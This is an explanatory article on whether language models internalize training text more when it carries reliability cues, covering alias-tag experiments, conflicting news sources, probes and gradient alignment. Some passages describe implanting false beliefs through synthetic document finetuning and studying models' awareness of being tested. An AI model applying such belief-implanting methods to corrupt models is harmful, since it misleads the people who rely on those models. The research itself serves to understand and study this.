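# Whether Language Models Learn More from Text That Signals Reliability or Authority

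## What it means for a model to learn more from one text than another

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, including encyclopedias, novels, advertisements and forum arguments, and adjust it until its probabilities fit that writing. The trained model can reproduce much of what the writing asserts. Because some of the writing is false or fictional, researchers have asked whether training gives equal weight to all of it. A model might learn a claim more readily when the text has a feature that has previously accompanied reliable information, such as a trusted source, an expert's name or a scholarly style.

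### How training changes a model

Everything a model retains from training sits in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a stretch of text into probabilities. Training repeats one small operation. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model compute a probability for each possible next word (strictly a token, which is a word or part of one), and compares the result with the word that actually follows. The mismatch is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. If the passage reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model had put 0.9 on "Paris", the loss at that word is about 0.11. If the passage reads "Rome" and the model had put 0.001 on it, the loss is about 6.9. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss fastest,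 and takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

After a training step, the model gives the observed word a slightly higher probability in the context where it appeared. The model uses the same weights in every context, so the step also changes its predictions elsewhere. Without those changes, the model could only repeat its training text.

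Language models are trained in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of openly released models. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then the models trained further on long documents. Post-training turned the resulting text predictor into an assistant. It began with supervised examples of good responses, followed by preference tuning, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the stages before post-training took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Because pretraining is expensive, most experiments on reliability use finetuning,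 which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text.

### Four senses of learning

The loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A model trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may simply give "Rome" a high probability when the same words appear again. Recall requires the model to produce the claim when someone asks about it in different words. Neither ability amounts to accepting the claim, since a person who has read a fantasy novel can predict and recall details of its geography without believing they are real.

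Internalization is the sense that matters most here. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) informally defines it as treating the content of a training example as true when answering related questions. Asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, a model that had internalized the sentence placing the tower in Rome would suggest a trip to Rome. In the action sense, the model also acts on the content. A model booking a user's trip to the tower would buy a ticket to Rome, even though nobody had asked it a question about the tower.

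A model can learn more from a text in one of these senses but not in another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model on invented aliases for famous people, some from a source that had proved reliable and some from one that had not. The training loss was essentially identical for both kinds of statement, but the model internalized more from the reliable source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many model-written documents that presuppose a chosen claim, to implant the falsehood that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model applied the false law when it solved physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to critique a passage containing it.

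### Why the loss is indifferent to truth

The loss compares the model's probabilities with the words in the text, whether or not the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written for general readers, notes that statements in pretraining text come with no "true/false" labels. Training pushes up the model's score for the observed word in proportion to one minus that word's probability, which in the Eiffel Tower example is 0.999 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "Paris". A surprising falsehood therefore gets a stronger push than a familiar truth, though an equally surprising truth would get the same push as the falsehood.

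A stronger training signal does not guarantee quick learning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models may learn finetuning examples with new facts more slowly than examples that fit what they already know. This slowdown depends on whether a claim is new to the model, so it affects true and false claims alike.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude from the same observation that a purely pretrained model may represent the world in detail and still have no beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text.

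*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether models favor the truth over equally frequent errors because the truth is consistent and errors vary. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the share of probability that fell on the correct solution, as against every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that merely matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59 percent, and smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When a single false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the score was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes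 the shortfall below 50 to the shorter length of the false solutions. Correct solutions had a slight advantage over those from one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, and he has no explanation for this. The study is a single-author preprint on toy mathematics, so it is weak evidence about news or history. Still, one would expect consistent errors from a popular myth or a well-made fictional world, and training mostly failed to filter out such errors here.

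*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These models are years older than today's assistants, but they show what models produce when they imitate web text and little else corrects them.

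The loss does not favor truth, so if a model discounts unreliable text, the discount must have another cause. One possible cause is that falsehoods cluster within documents, so a model that picks up early signs of an unreliable document can predict the rest of it better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event had really happened. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with a probability of 0.00044, but the observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. In the paper's simplified setting, the gain from detecting unreliable documents is at most one bit per prediction, when half of all documents are false. By the same formula, it drops to about 0.08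 bits when one document in a hundred is false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a similar idea in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggested that truthful writers share features of style and content, and that a model can learn to represent the group without any labels for truth.

Post-training could also lead a model to discount unreliable text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that human raters can reward truthful answers, which trains the model toward truth in a way that next-word prediction does not. But neither account shows that the model stores less of what unreliable text claims. A model could detect that a document is dubious, use that to predict its words well, and still end up with weights that reproduce the document's claims in other contexts.

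### What an ideal reader would do

Probability theory supplies a standard of comparison. An ideal Bayesian reader revises a belief by asking how much likelier the text would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text, if the claim is true) ÷ P(text, if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If the claim appears in a source that is nine times more likely to print it if it is true than if it is false, the odds become 9 to 9 and belief rises to 0.5. If it appears instead in a novel whose author would have written it whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.1, however vivid the scene. A source that favors falsehoods should lower belief, so a ratio of one third reduces it from 0.1 to about 0.04.

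The ratio depends on both the source and the claim. From a thriller set in Paris, an ideal reader learns nothing about whether the hero exists but quite a lot about the street plan, since novelists usually get streets right. It also matters whether sources are independent. A second source with a ratio of nine would raise belief from 0.5 to 0.9 if it worked separately from the first, but a website that had copied the first source would add nothing.

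Gradient descent updates the weights again for every copy of a document, whether or not the copies are independent. Developers partly correct for this by removing duplicates. They also weight sources themselves. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeated high-quality text more often in the Olmo 3 training mix. A model can thus learn more from good sources because it was trained on them more often, without responding to any cue, so an experiment on cues has to hold the number of exposures fixed.

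Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, made the comparison with an ideal reader precise by using a Bayesian model. They trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences about people and places, fitted the Bayesian model to the same sentences, and then changed single facts in the language model by further training. The language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's. The researchers also object to the usual form of such edits. A sentence like "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or supporting evidence, so even an ideal reader could not tell how much to trust it. They think next-word prediction has little to do with revising beliefs, but they cite the alias experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as a sign that models may have some ability to do so.

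A pretrained model may have no single set of beliefs to revise, which makes it especially hard to judge what the model learns from fiction. It may instead simulate the many authors in its corpus and produce whichever author's views suit the context. Such a model could correctly learn from a novel that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome in that story. It would err only if it applied that claim when answering a traveler's question.

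### How researchers measure belief

Experimenters mostly set aside whether models have beliefs in the philosophical sense and measure behavior that would go with belief. The simplest method is to ask the model directly. Slocum and colleagues asked a model open questions about the implanted claim and had a second model judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The implanted belief rate is the share of answers that fit the false version. This rate depends on which answers are counted. The published rates exclude refusals, and in the tests on recent events the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time, compared with about a fifth for the finetuned model. Direct questions also cannot show whether a model accepts a claim or is only reciting it or playing a role.

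Indirect questions are harder to answer by repeating memorized text. Slocum and colleagues implanted in models the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked them for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. A low score is ambiguous because the model may have learned the claim but failed to connect it with ovens wearing out. A high score can also mislead, because models that were only given the false claim in their instructions did well on these tasks.

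Challenge is included as a test because those same models did badly under it. The researchers either told a model that its training had contained something false and that it should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. Instructed models often gave up the claim. This test is also imperfect, since a model that post-training has made agreeable might abandon a true claim under the same pressure.

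A probe tests a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a sentence, rather than its answers. A researcher fits a simple classifier to these activations to tell true statements from false ones, then applies it to the implanted claim. It is uncertain what the classifier detects. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a widely used source of such probes, relied on simple, uncontroversial statements and did not try to separate "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people", a distinction that matters for a study of authority.

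Probes and answers can also give different results. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the two in six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes recovered the truth of statements with and without negation almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, however, post-training made their answers worse on average, even though they represented the relevant information. A change in a model's answers after training may therefore reflect a change in how it uses what it already represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough to identify a belief inside a model. It adds uniformity across subjects and whether the model uses the representation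 to produce its output as two more standards.

### Cues to reliability, and the case of AI risk

A reliability cue is any feature of a text that correlates with the text being true or useful. Source labels, such as a web address above the document or the random strings that stood for sources in the alias experiments, are the cleanest to study because they are separate from the claim. A named authority appears inside the text, as when a sentence credits a finding to a university or a health agency. Register, the style of language suited to a setting, runs through every sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues contrast the formal style of Wikipedia with the casual style of social media, and warn that in natural text such style is hard to separate from topic and from how often a claim appears. A text can also state explicitly that what follows is true, false or fictional.

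Explicit statements about a text, such as a title page that marks it as fiction, have a plain meaning, while a web address helps only a model that has already learned about that site's track record. But these statements are easily separated from the text they describe. A long novel exceeds even the roughly 65,000 tokens that Olmo 3 can process at once, so a model that trains on it in pieces will see most of its pages without the title page.

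Researchers write about the dangers of AI in earnest, often in technical language and under the names of known institutions, while stories about murderous machines are usually recognizable as fiction. If models learn more from text with signs of reliability, the researchers' writing should affect what models output about AI, and perhaps how they behave, more than the stories do. Whether it does depends on how strongly those signs affect learning from ordinary documents, and on whether training on text about AI changes a model's behavior at all.

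## Experiments in which one source proves reliable and another does not

In ordinary text, a source's reliability is hard to separate from its style, its topics and how often other websites repeat it. The alias experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues remove these differences by using two random strings of characters as "sources". The strings initially mean nothing to the model. The researchers give one string a record of true statements and the other a record of false ones. If the model later learns more from new statements labeled with the string that has the good record, only the difference in records can account for it.

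### Two stages of training

The researchers took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers from a database of notable people. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with an alias, a random five-character string that always stood for the same person.

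They also blurred the dates, giving only the century for years before 1900 and only the decade for years from 1900 to 1999, because an exact date can identify a person by itself. If a training question revealed that the alias abc was born on 20 July 356 BC, the model could work out that abc was Alexander the Great. A statement that abc was Alexander would then add almost nothing, and the experiment depends on such statements being useful.

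A definition is a short statement that links an alias to a person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The alias is xyz, shortened to three letters for readability, and qwerty is the define tag, a string that represents the source. The researchers left out the word "define" so that the model could not draw on what it had learned about definitions in pretraining. A more natural wording also worked, with the tag followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

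The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an openly released language model, and finetuned it by ordinary next-word prediction. Each definition and each question was a separate training example, so the model never had a definition in its context while it predicted an answer. It could use the definition of xyz to answer a question about xyz only if it had stored the link in its weights.

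In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and on questions about the same aliases. Suppose that qwerty is the reliable tag and asdfgh the unreliable one. The training set contains "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, as separate examples, questions whose answers say that xyz was a queen and was born in the 1st century BC. It also contains "asdfgh abc Socrates", but the answers about abc describe a king who died in the 19th century. The answers about abc all fit one real person, who is not Socrates. Relying on definitions tagged qwerty therefore helps the model predict the answers, while relying on definitions tagged asdfgh makes its predictions worse.

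In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "asdfgh qwe Curie", with no questions about bgn or qwe. Afterwards the researchers ask what bgn and qwe did, and they count "scientist" as correct for both. A model that has internalized the statement about bgn will answer "scientist". If it has not internalized the statement about qwe, it will guess something like "king", which is sensible because the data include many royals.

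Each run of the experiment divided the 4,000 people as follows.

| Stage | People | Training examples | Tag on the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | False definitions, and questions that use the alias | Unreliable |
| 1 | 1,000 | True definitions, and questions that use the alias | Reliable |
| 1 | 400 | Questions that use the alias | No definitions |
| 1 | 400 | Questions that use the real name | No definitions |
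| 2 | 320 | True definitions | Reliable |
| 2 | 320 | True definitions | Unreliable |
| 2 | 320 | True definitions | New, with no record |
| 2 | 240 | None | No definitions |

The researchers trained the model for 20 passes over the first-stage data and 10 passes over the second-stage data. For each person in the first stage, they trained on five of the six questions and kept one for testing. For people in the second stage, they used all six questions for testing. The score is the share of the model's answers that exactly match an accepted answer. This score is well above zero even for the 240 people whose aliases never appeared in training, since a question about gender has very few possible answers.

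### The effect of a good record

After the first stage, the model answered the held-out questions better when the training set had included a reliable definition of the alias than when it had included no definition. False definitions made the answers slightly worse than no definition. The model had therefore absorbed some of the content under the unreliable tag, even though that tag marked only falsehoods and learning them could only hurt its predictions. It learned less from these definitions than from the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues noted in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), the first version of the paper, that usefulness for predicting other text cannot be the only reason why a model internalizes a statement. The later version suggests that the model may associate the alias with the name simply because they appear side by side.

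The main result comes from the second stage, in which the model answered questions about new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag than when they carried the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases and tags and a new division of the people, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of tags or names.

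Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Its training data held no questions about the new aliases, so a model that ignored the tags could have fitted the definitions equally well. The first stage must have left the weights in a state where training on a statement changed later answers more if the statement carried the reliable tag than if it carried the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it usually requires algorithms built for the purpose, but here ordinary finetuning produced it as a by-product. The 2023 version of the paper called it "meta-out-of-context learning", a name the researchers dropped because many people found it confusing.

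The scoring leaves some doubt about what the model learned from statements with the unreliable tag. After the first stage, the model may take "asdfgh qwe Curie" to mean that qwe is *not* Curie. It would then do badly on questions about qwe even if it had fully learned that qwe is not Curie.

The alias experiment compares the best possible source with the worst possible one, and few natural sources are as consistently wrong as the second. Expert writing and fiction differ less in reliability, since a novelist is usually indifferent to the facts rather than consistently wrong about them.

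### A tag with no record

The researchers also asked for identities directly, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" and "Who is xyz?" No question of this kind appears in the training data. The model did worse on these questions overall, but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger. For aliases with false definitions, the model never named the person the training answers described, even though it had learned facts about the alias from those answers.

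The second stage included a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for names, the model did better on aliases under the new tag than on those under the reliable tag. If a good record makes a model learn more and a bad record makes it learn less, a tag with no record should have had an effect between the two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain why this did not happen. In a variant that mixed all the data into a single stage of training, the model did better on definitions under the reliable tag.

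On these direct questions, the two-stage result is better evidence that models discount sources with a bad record than that they favor sources with a good one, although the paper's title refers to models trusting more reliable sources. The first stage lowered learning under both familiar tags, and lowered it further under the tag that had been wrong. If the same held for ordinary documents, models would learn no less from an essay by an unknown author than from one by a trusted institution, though they might learn more from either than from a source that had often been wrong.

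### Sources that are only mostly right

In the main experiment, each tag predicted perfectly whether a definition was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made both tags wrong some of the time. At a setting of 0.95, 95 percent of the definitions under the reliable tag were true and 95 percent of those under the unreliable tag were false. At 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model internalized definitions only according to whether the training answers supported them. The difference in how much the model internalized definitions under the two tags grew as the setting rose from 0.5.

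At 0.95, the tag affected the model's answers more than the truth of the definition did. A false definition under the reliable tag might, for example, link xyz to Cleopatra although five training answers describe a 19th-century king. After training, the researchers asked "Who is xyz?" and recorded how often the model answered with the name in the definition. It did so more often for false definitions under the reliable tag than for true definitions under the unreliable one.

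An ideal reader would start with odds of 19 to 1 that a definition under the reliable tag was true, but would rule out Cleopatra after a single answer placing xyz in the 19th century, because the answers in this data are never wrong. The model was trained on the contradicting evidence many times and still gave more weight to the source. One reason may be that it was never trained on questions asking for a name, so it had little occasion to use the evidence about xyz to work out who xyz was.

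### Word order and batch size

The three parts of a definition, the tag, the alias and the person's name, can be arranged in six orders. The effect was clearest when the name came last, whether the tag or the alias came first. When the alias followed the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model could hardly answer direct questions, and the tags made no difference to its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this with the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

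One of the six orders puts the tag at the end, after the alias and the name. In that position, the tag had no reliable effect on direct questions and a weaker effect on the ordinary ones. The model has not yet seen the tag when it predicts the name, so its prediction cannot depend on the source. If ordinary documents behave like these three-part strings, a web address at the top of a page is better placed to influence learning than an author's biography at the bottom.

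The effect also depended on the size of the training batch, the group of examples whose gradients the training program averages before it changes the weights. In tests with a Pythia model of 1 billion weights, trained on all the data in one stage, larger batches weakened the effect. It practically disappeared when a single batch contained the entire dataset. The trend may not hold at every batch size, since the published results show possible signs of a reversal at 32 examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat the dependence on batch size as a clue to the mechanism. This dependence also makes the result harder to extend to pretraining, where developers use far larger batches than the 256 short examples of the main experiment.

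### Other models and other data

The effect first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. This may be because larger models have learned more facts, rather than because they are better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model can detect that the answers about abc contradict "asdfgh abc Socrates" only if it has already learned that Socrates did not live in the 19th century.

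A second dataset covered about 6,900 subjects, mostly films, books and other creative works, with four questions about each, such as who published a work or where its story is set. The 2.8-billion-parameter model again internalized more from text with the reliable tag, on every type of question. On the ordinary test questions, the gap seemed smaller than in the dataset about famous people, which the researchers attributed to the harder material.

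Other families of models gave mixed results. On the questions about famous people, the effect appeared in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, and in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. On the harder dataset, about creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. The results for T5, an older model that reads an input and then writes a separate output, are hard to interpret. With two stages of training, T5 showed the effect for famous people but not for creative works. With a single stage, something similar appeared on both datasets while the model's accuracy was falling, and the researchers say it is unclear what was happening. T5 could answer almost none of the direct questions about identity.

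All of these models had already learned about the world in pretraining. To test whether that was necessary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on an artificial task with 8,000 aliases, each standing for a number from 0 to 99. A definition looked like "qwerty xyz 42", and a question asked whether xyz's number appeared in a list of eight numbers. After the same two stages, the small model also learned more from definitions under the reliable tag, in a test that the researchers repeated 50 times.

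In the standard version of this task, the researchers trained the model on 12 questions about each alias. When they raised that number, accuracy on the test questions rose as high as 99 percent, but definitions stopped making any difference in either stage. The model could infer an alias's number from the questions alone, so definitions didn't help it, and distinguishing good definitions from bad ones had no benefit. Similarly, the source of a claim may matter little on a topic where the training text already offers plenty of direct evidence.

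In the last variation, the researchers used images instead of text. They trained an image classifier with 28.6 million weights on pictures that each contained a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits. The digit grid served as the alias, and each of its nine cells had a hidden letter. In a "definition", the training target gave all nine letters. In a "question", a border marked one digit and the model had to supply its letter. A row of black and white squares along the top of the picture served as the tag. The classifier also learned more from definitions with the reliable pattern, provided the data included at least about 50 pairs of digit grids and letter grids, and the effect grew with the number of pairs. This result suggests that the effect comes from a general feature of training by gradient descent and does not require any understanding of what a source is.

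For comparison, the researchers also put each definition directly before the question in the same prompt. After training on such examples, the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one, even for people it had not seen before. Language models commonly pick up such patterns from text in the prompt. In the main experiment, however, the model sees the question alone, and the tag influences its answer long after it saw the definition.

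### Limits of the alias experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues name several weaknesses of their work. They consider the main one to be that they cannot conclusively explain the effect. They also measure internalization through particular tasks without formally defining it. Their language models went through the same data many times, whereas developers usually train on most documents only once or a few times. The image experiment partly addresses this weakness, because its program drew new pictures at every step and the classifier almost never saw the same one twice. The researchers used only toy datasets, and they call for tests on the kind of data used to train real language models.

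To explain the result to a wider audience, Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a post on the message board 4chan stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. They suggest that a model would learn more from the Wikipedia page. None of the experiments used text from either site, and extending the result from random tags to websites requires several further assumptions. The model would have to learn during pretraining that the two sites clearly differ in reliability, although both contain true and false statements about thousands of subjects. It would also have to recognize each site from cues scattered through the text, and those cues would have to affect what it learns despite the many other features that distinguish documents, whereas in the alias experiments a single string at a fixed position is the only sign of reliability.

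Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who led the project, restated the finding in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), alongside a related one. He finetuned models on one dataset after another and then examined their activations as they processed examples from each. The average activations for the datasets lay along a line in the order of training, and simple classifiers could tell early from late material with about 90 percent accuracy. A model can thus retain traces of when it learned something as well as respond to the apparent quality of the source. The second result does not show that models give either early or late material more credence.

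### Two news sources that disagree

The alias experiments never give a model two sources that contradict each other about the same thing. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested that case in *Taken out of context*, a study of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether someone is testing it. They reasoned that a model learning about AI systems from the web will find claims that are out of date, mistaken or dishonest, and that it needs some way to tell which sources to follow.

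The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For each chatbot, the training data included two conflicting descriptions, one from each outlet. TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it does something else. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which agreed with one of the two versions. Like the questions and answers in the alias experiments, these unlabeled descriptions showed which outlet was right. An outlet's reliability was the share of cases in which the unlabeled descriptions agreed with it. The researchers finetuned the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and then asked it what the other 20 chatbots do.

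| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

These figures are averages over five training runs. The even split provides a check on whether the model favored TechNews from the start, as it might on a question about chatbots because of the outlet's name. The result of 60 percent suggests at most a mild preference of that kind. At a reliability of 75 percent, the model followed TechNews in 92 percent of cases, so it did not simply reproduce the proportions in its training data. An ideal reader who had to choose one answer would always pick the more reliable outlet's.

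This test and the alias experiments measure different things, so the apparently far larger effect here can't be compared directly with the small gap there. Berglund and colleagues made the model choose between rival claims, where even a slight lean toward one source can decide nearly every answer. In the alias experiments the model faced no rival claim, and its score depended on whether it had learned a single statement well enough to use it.

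Their design also cannot show that a source's record changes how much a model learns from later text, because the model trained on all the descriptions in one stage. It could have stored both versions of each claim equally well, each with its outlet, and selected the TechNews version only when it had to answer. It might also have learned that a description without an outlet repeats what TechNews wrote, which would produce the same high scores whether or not the model treated TechNews as truthful. The alias experiments separate earlier learning from later learning by adding a second stage, in which the model trains on new statements after it has seen each source's record.

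The test also required only recall, since the model had to state each chatbot's task but not perform it. In another experiment in *Taken out of context*, the researchers finetuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, reworded in hundreds of ways, and then asked the models to respond as those chatbots would. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost as well as possible. But when the largest GPT-3 model had to act on them, for example by replying in German to a question in English, it succeeded only 17 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent before finetuning. Berglund and colleagues also tried combining the two tests, so that the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, but the early results were inconclusive.

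## Why a reliability cue could change what training stores

In the alias experiments, the model later answered questions about a statement better when it had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, even though the training losses on the two kinds of statement were nearly identical. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible explanations. Training on statements with the reliable tag may move the weights in a direction that also helps with questions, the model may retrieve such statements more readily, or the tags may come to mean "true" and "false". The truthful-persona account of Joshi and colleagues starts instead from natural text and the features that truthful writers share.

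### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment is the degree to which two training examples push the weights in the same direction. A short calculation shows why it matters. Let s be a statement, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin", and q a question about it, such as "What did bgn do?" The gradient for the question, g_q, lists how fast the loss on the question rises as each weight rises. If the weights move by a small amount d, that loss changes by about g_q · d, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A training step on the statement moves the weights by d = −η g_s, where η is the learning rate and g_s the gradient for the statement. Substituting this for d gives

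change in loss on q ≈ −η (g_q · g_s)

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose, for illustration, that every gradient has length 10 and the learning rate is 0.001. One step on a statement lowers the loss on that statement by 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1, whichever tag it carries. If the cosine between the statement's gradient and the question's gradient is 0.10 with the reliable tag, the same step lowers the loss on the question by 0.01. If the cosine is 0.02 with the unreliable tag, the loss on the question falls by only 0.002. After ten such steps, with the gradients unchanged, the probability of a correct one-word answer would rise from 20 percent to 22.1 percent with the reliable tag and 20.4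 percent with the unreliable one. The training loss on the statements would look the same for both tags throughout, as it did in the experiment. The formula is only a guide to the experiment, because it holds for small steps of plain gradient descent and the researchers used Adafactor, a training method that rescales each update.

Why would the first stage of training create such a difference? Krasheninnikov and colleagues point to a known side effect of training in small batches. Suppose the program takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B. The step on A has already moved the weights by the time the program computes the gradient for B, which changes that gradient slightly. Averaged over both orders, the extra movement is

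(η² ÷ 2) × gradient of (g_A · g_B)

so it pushes the weights toward places where the two batches' gradients have a larger dot product. For true definitions this push does no harm, since a step on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" that also shifts the answers about xyz toward Cleopatra makes those answers more accurate. For false definitions it conflicts with the training answers, because a step on "asdfgh abc Socrates" that made the model describe abc as a Greek philosopher would raise the loss on every question about abc. On this hypothesis, training therefore brings definitions and questions into line under the reliable tag more than under the unreliable one, and new statements with the same tags inherit the difference.

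The researchers tested this after the first stage, before the model had trained on any second-stage definitions. For each new alias, they computed the gradients of its definition and of the questions about it across all the model's weights, then averaged the cosines between them. Over ten runs, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with those of their questions than the gradients of definitions with the unreliable tag did. The researchers show this gap in a graph but give no number for it, so the 0.10 and 0.02 above illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements.

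Another measure did not fit the theory about small batches, which concerns the variance of gradients and therefore the squared distance between them. For the second-stage aliases, that distance was similar under the two tags or even larger under the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is because the reliable definitions had longer gradients, and two long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. But longer gradients also raise the dot product, so part of the reliable tag's advantage may come from the length of the gradients rather than their direction. Because of memory limits, the researchers compared each definition only with questions about the same alias, which leaves open whether the reliable definitions were also more aligned with questions about other people.

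The hypothesis implies that larger batches should weaken the effect, because the pressure toward alignment is inversely proportional to batch size. Larger batches did weaken it in both the 2.8-billion-weight model of the main experiment and the smaller model, and a batch of about 16,000 examples, nearly the whole dataset, almost eliminated it. But accuracy also fell on every other part of the data, so the gap between the two tags could have shrunk because the model learned less overall, for reasons unrelated to alignment. A batch of 256 also gives the model more than 60 updates in each pass through the data, compared with one for the full batch. A fairer test would compare models that had reached the same overall accuracy with different batch sizes.

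The evidence is also somewhat circular. By the formula above, if a statement's gradient is aligned with a question's gradient, then training on the statement will help with the question, almost by definition. The cosine measurement therefore detects the effect early more than it explains it. The claim that small-batch training produces the alignment would explain it, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is the cause.

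### Selective retrieval

Another possibility is that the model stores both kinds of statement but uses them differently. In the first stage, it would store definitions in slightly different places in its weights depending on their tags, and learn to draw on the reliable ones when answering questions because only those help. In the second stage, it would store new definitions near older ones with the same tag, and so continue to draw more on those tagged as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this explanation as compatible with gradient alignment, which would explain why training favors the effect, while selective retrieval would explain how the weights produce it.

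In one version of this hypothesis, the model identifies an alias in a question as one whose definition came from the unreliable source. This is easy to test, because the model's activations should then contain some trace of the tag. The researchers trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict from a question which tag the alias's definition had carried. They tested the probe on aliases it had not been trained on, with the two tags equally common, so guessing would score 50 percent.

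The probe failed when definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, even at detecting whether the training data had defined the alias. It succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. The reversal curse may explain the difference. When the alias comes before the tag, the model trains on predicting the tag from the alias, and it can make the same prediction when the alias appears in a question. When the tag comes first, the model trains only on predicting the alias from the tag, which is the reverse of what the test requires.

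The model learned more from reliably tagged definitions in both orders, including the one where the probe found no tag. The tag also matched the truth of the definition perfectly, so the model probably was not checking the definition's accuracy either. In a 2024 summary of the work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the selective-retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a contradiction would be, since the model might encode the tag in a way that a weighted sum cannot pick up. The success with the other word order at least shows that the method can find a tag. Krasheninnikov's thesis reports that activations can also retain traces of when a model learned about an alias. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model for 30 more passes over all its data in mixed order, so nothing in that training required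 it to keep early and late aliases apart. Linear probes still distinguished the two with about 63 percent accuracy. It is therefore a little surprising that the probe found no such trace of a definition's source. However, *Fresh in memory* used 16,000 aliases, so its probes had more examples to learn from.

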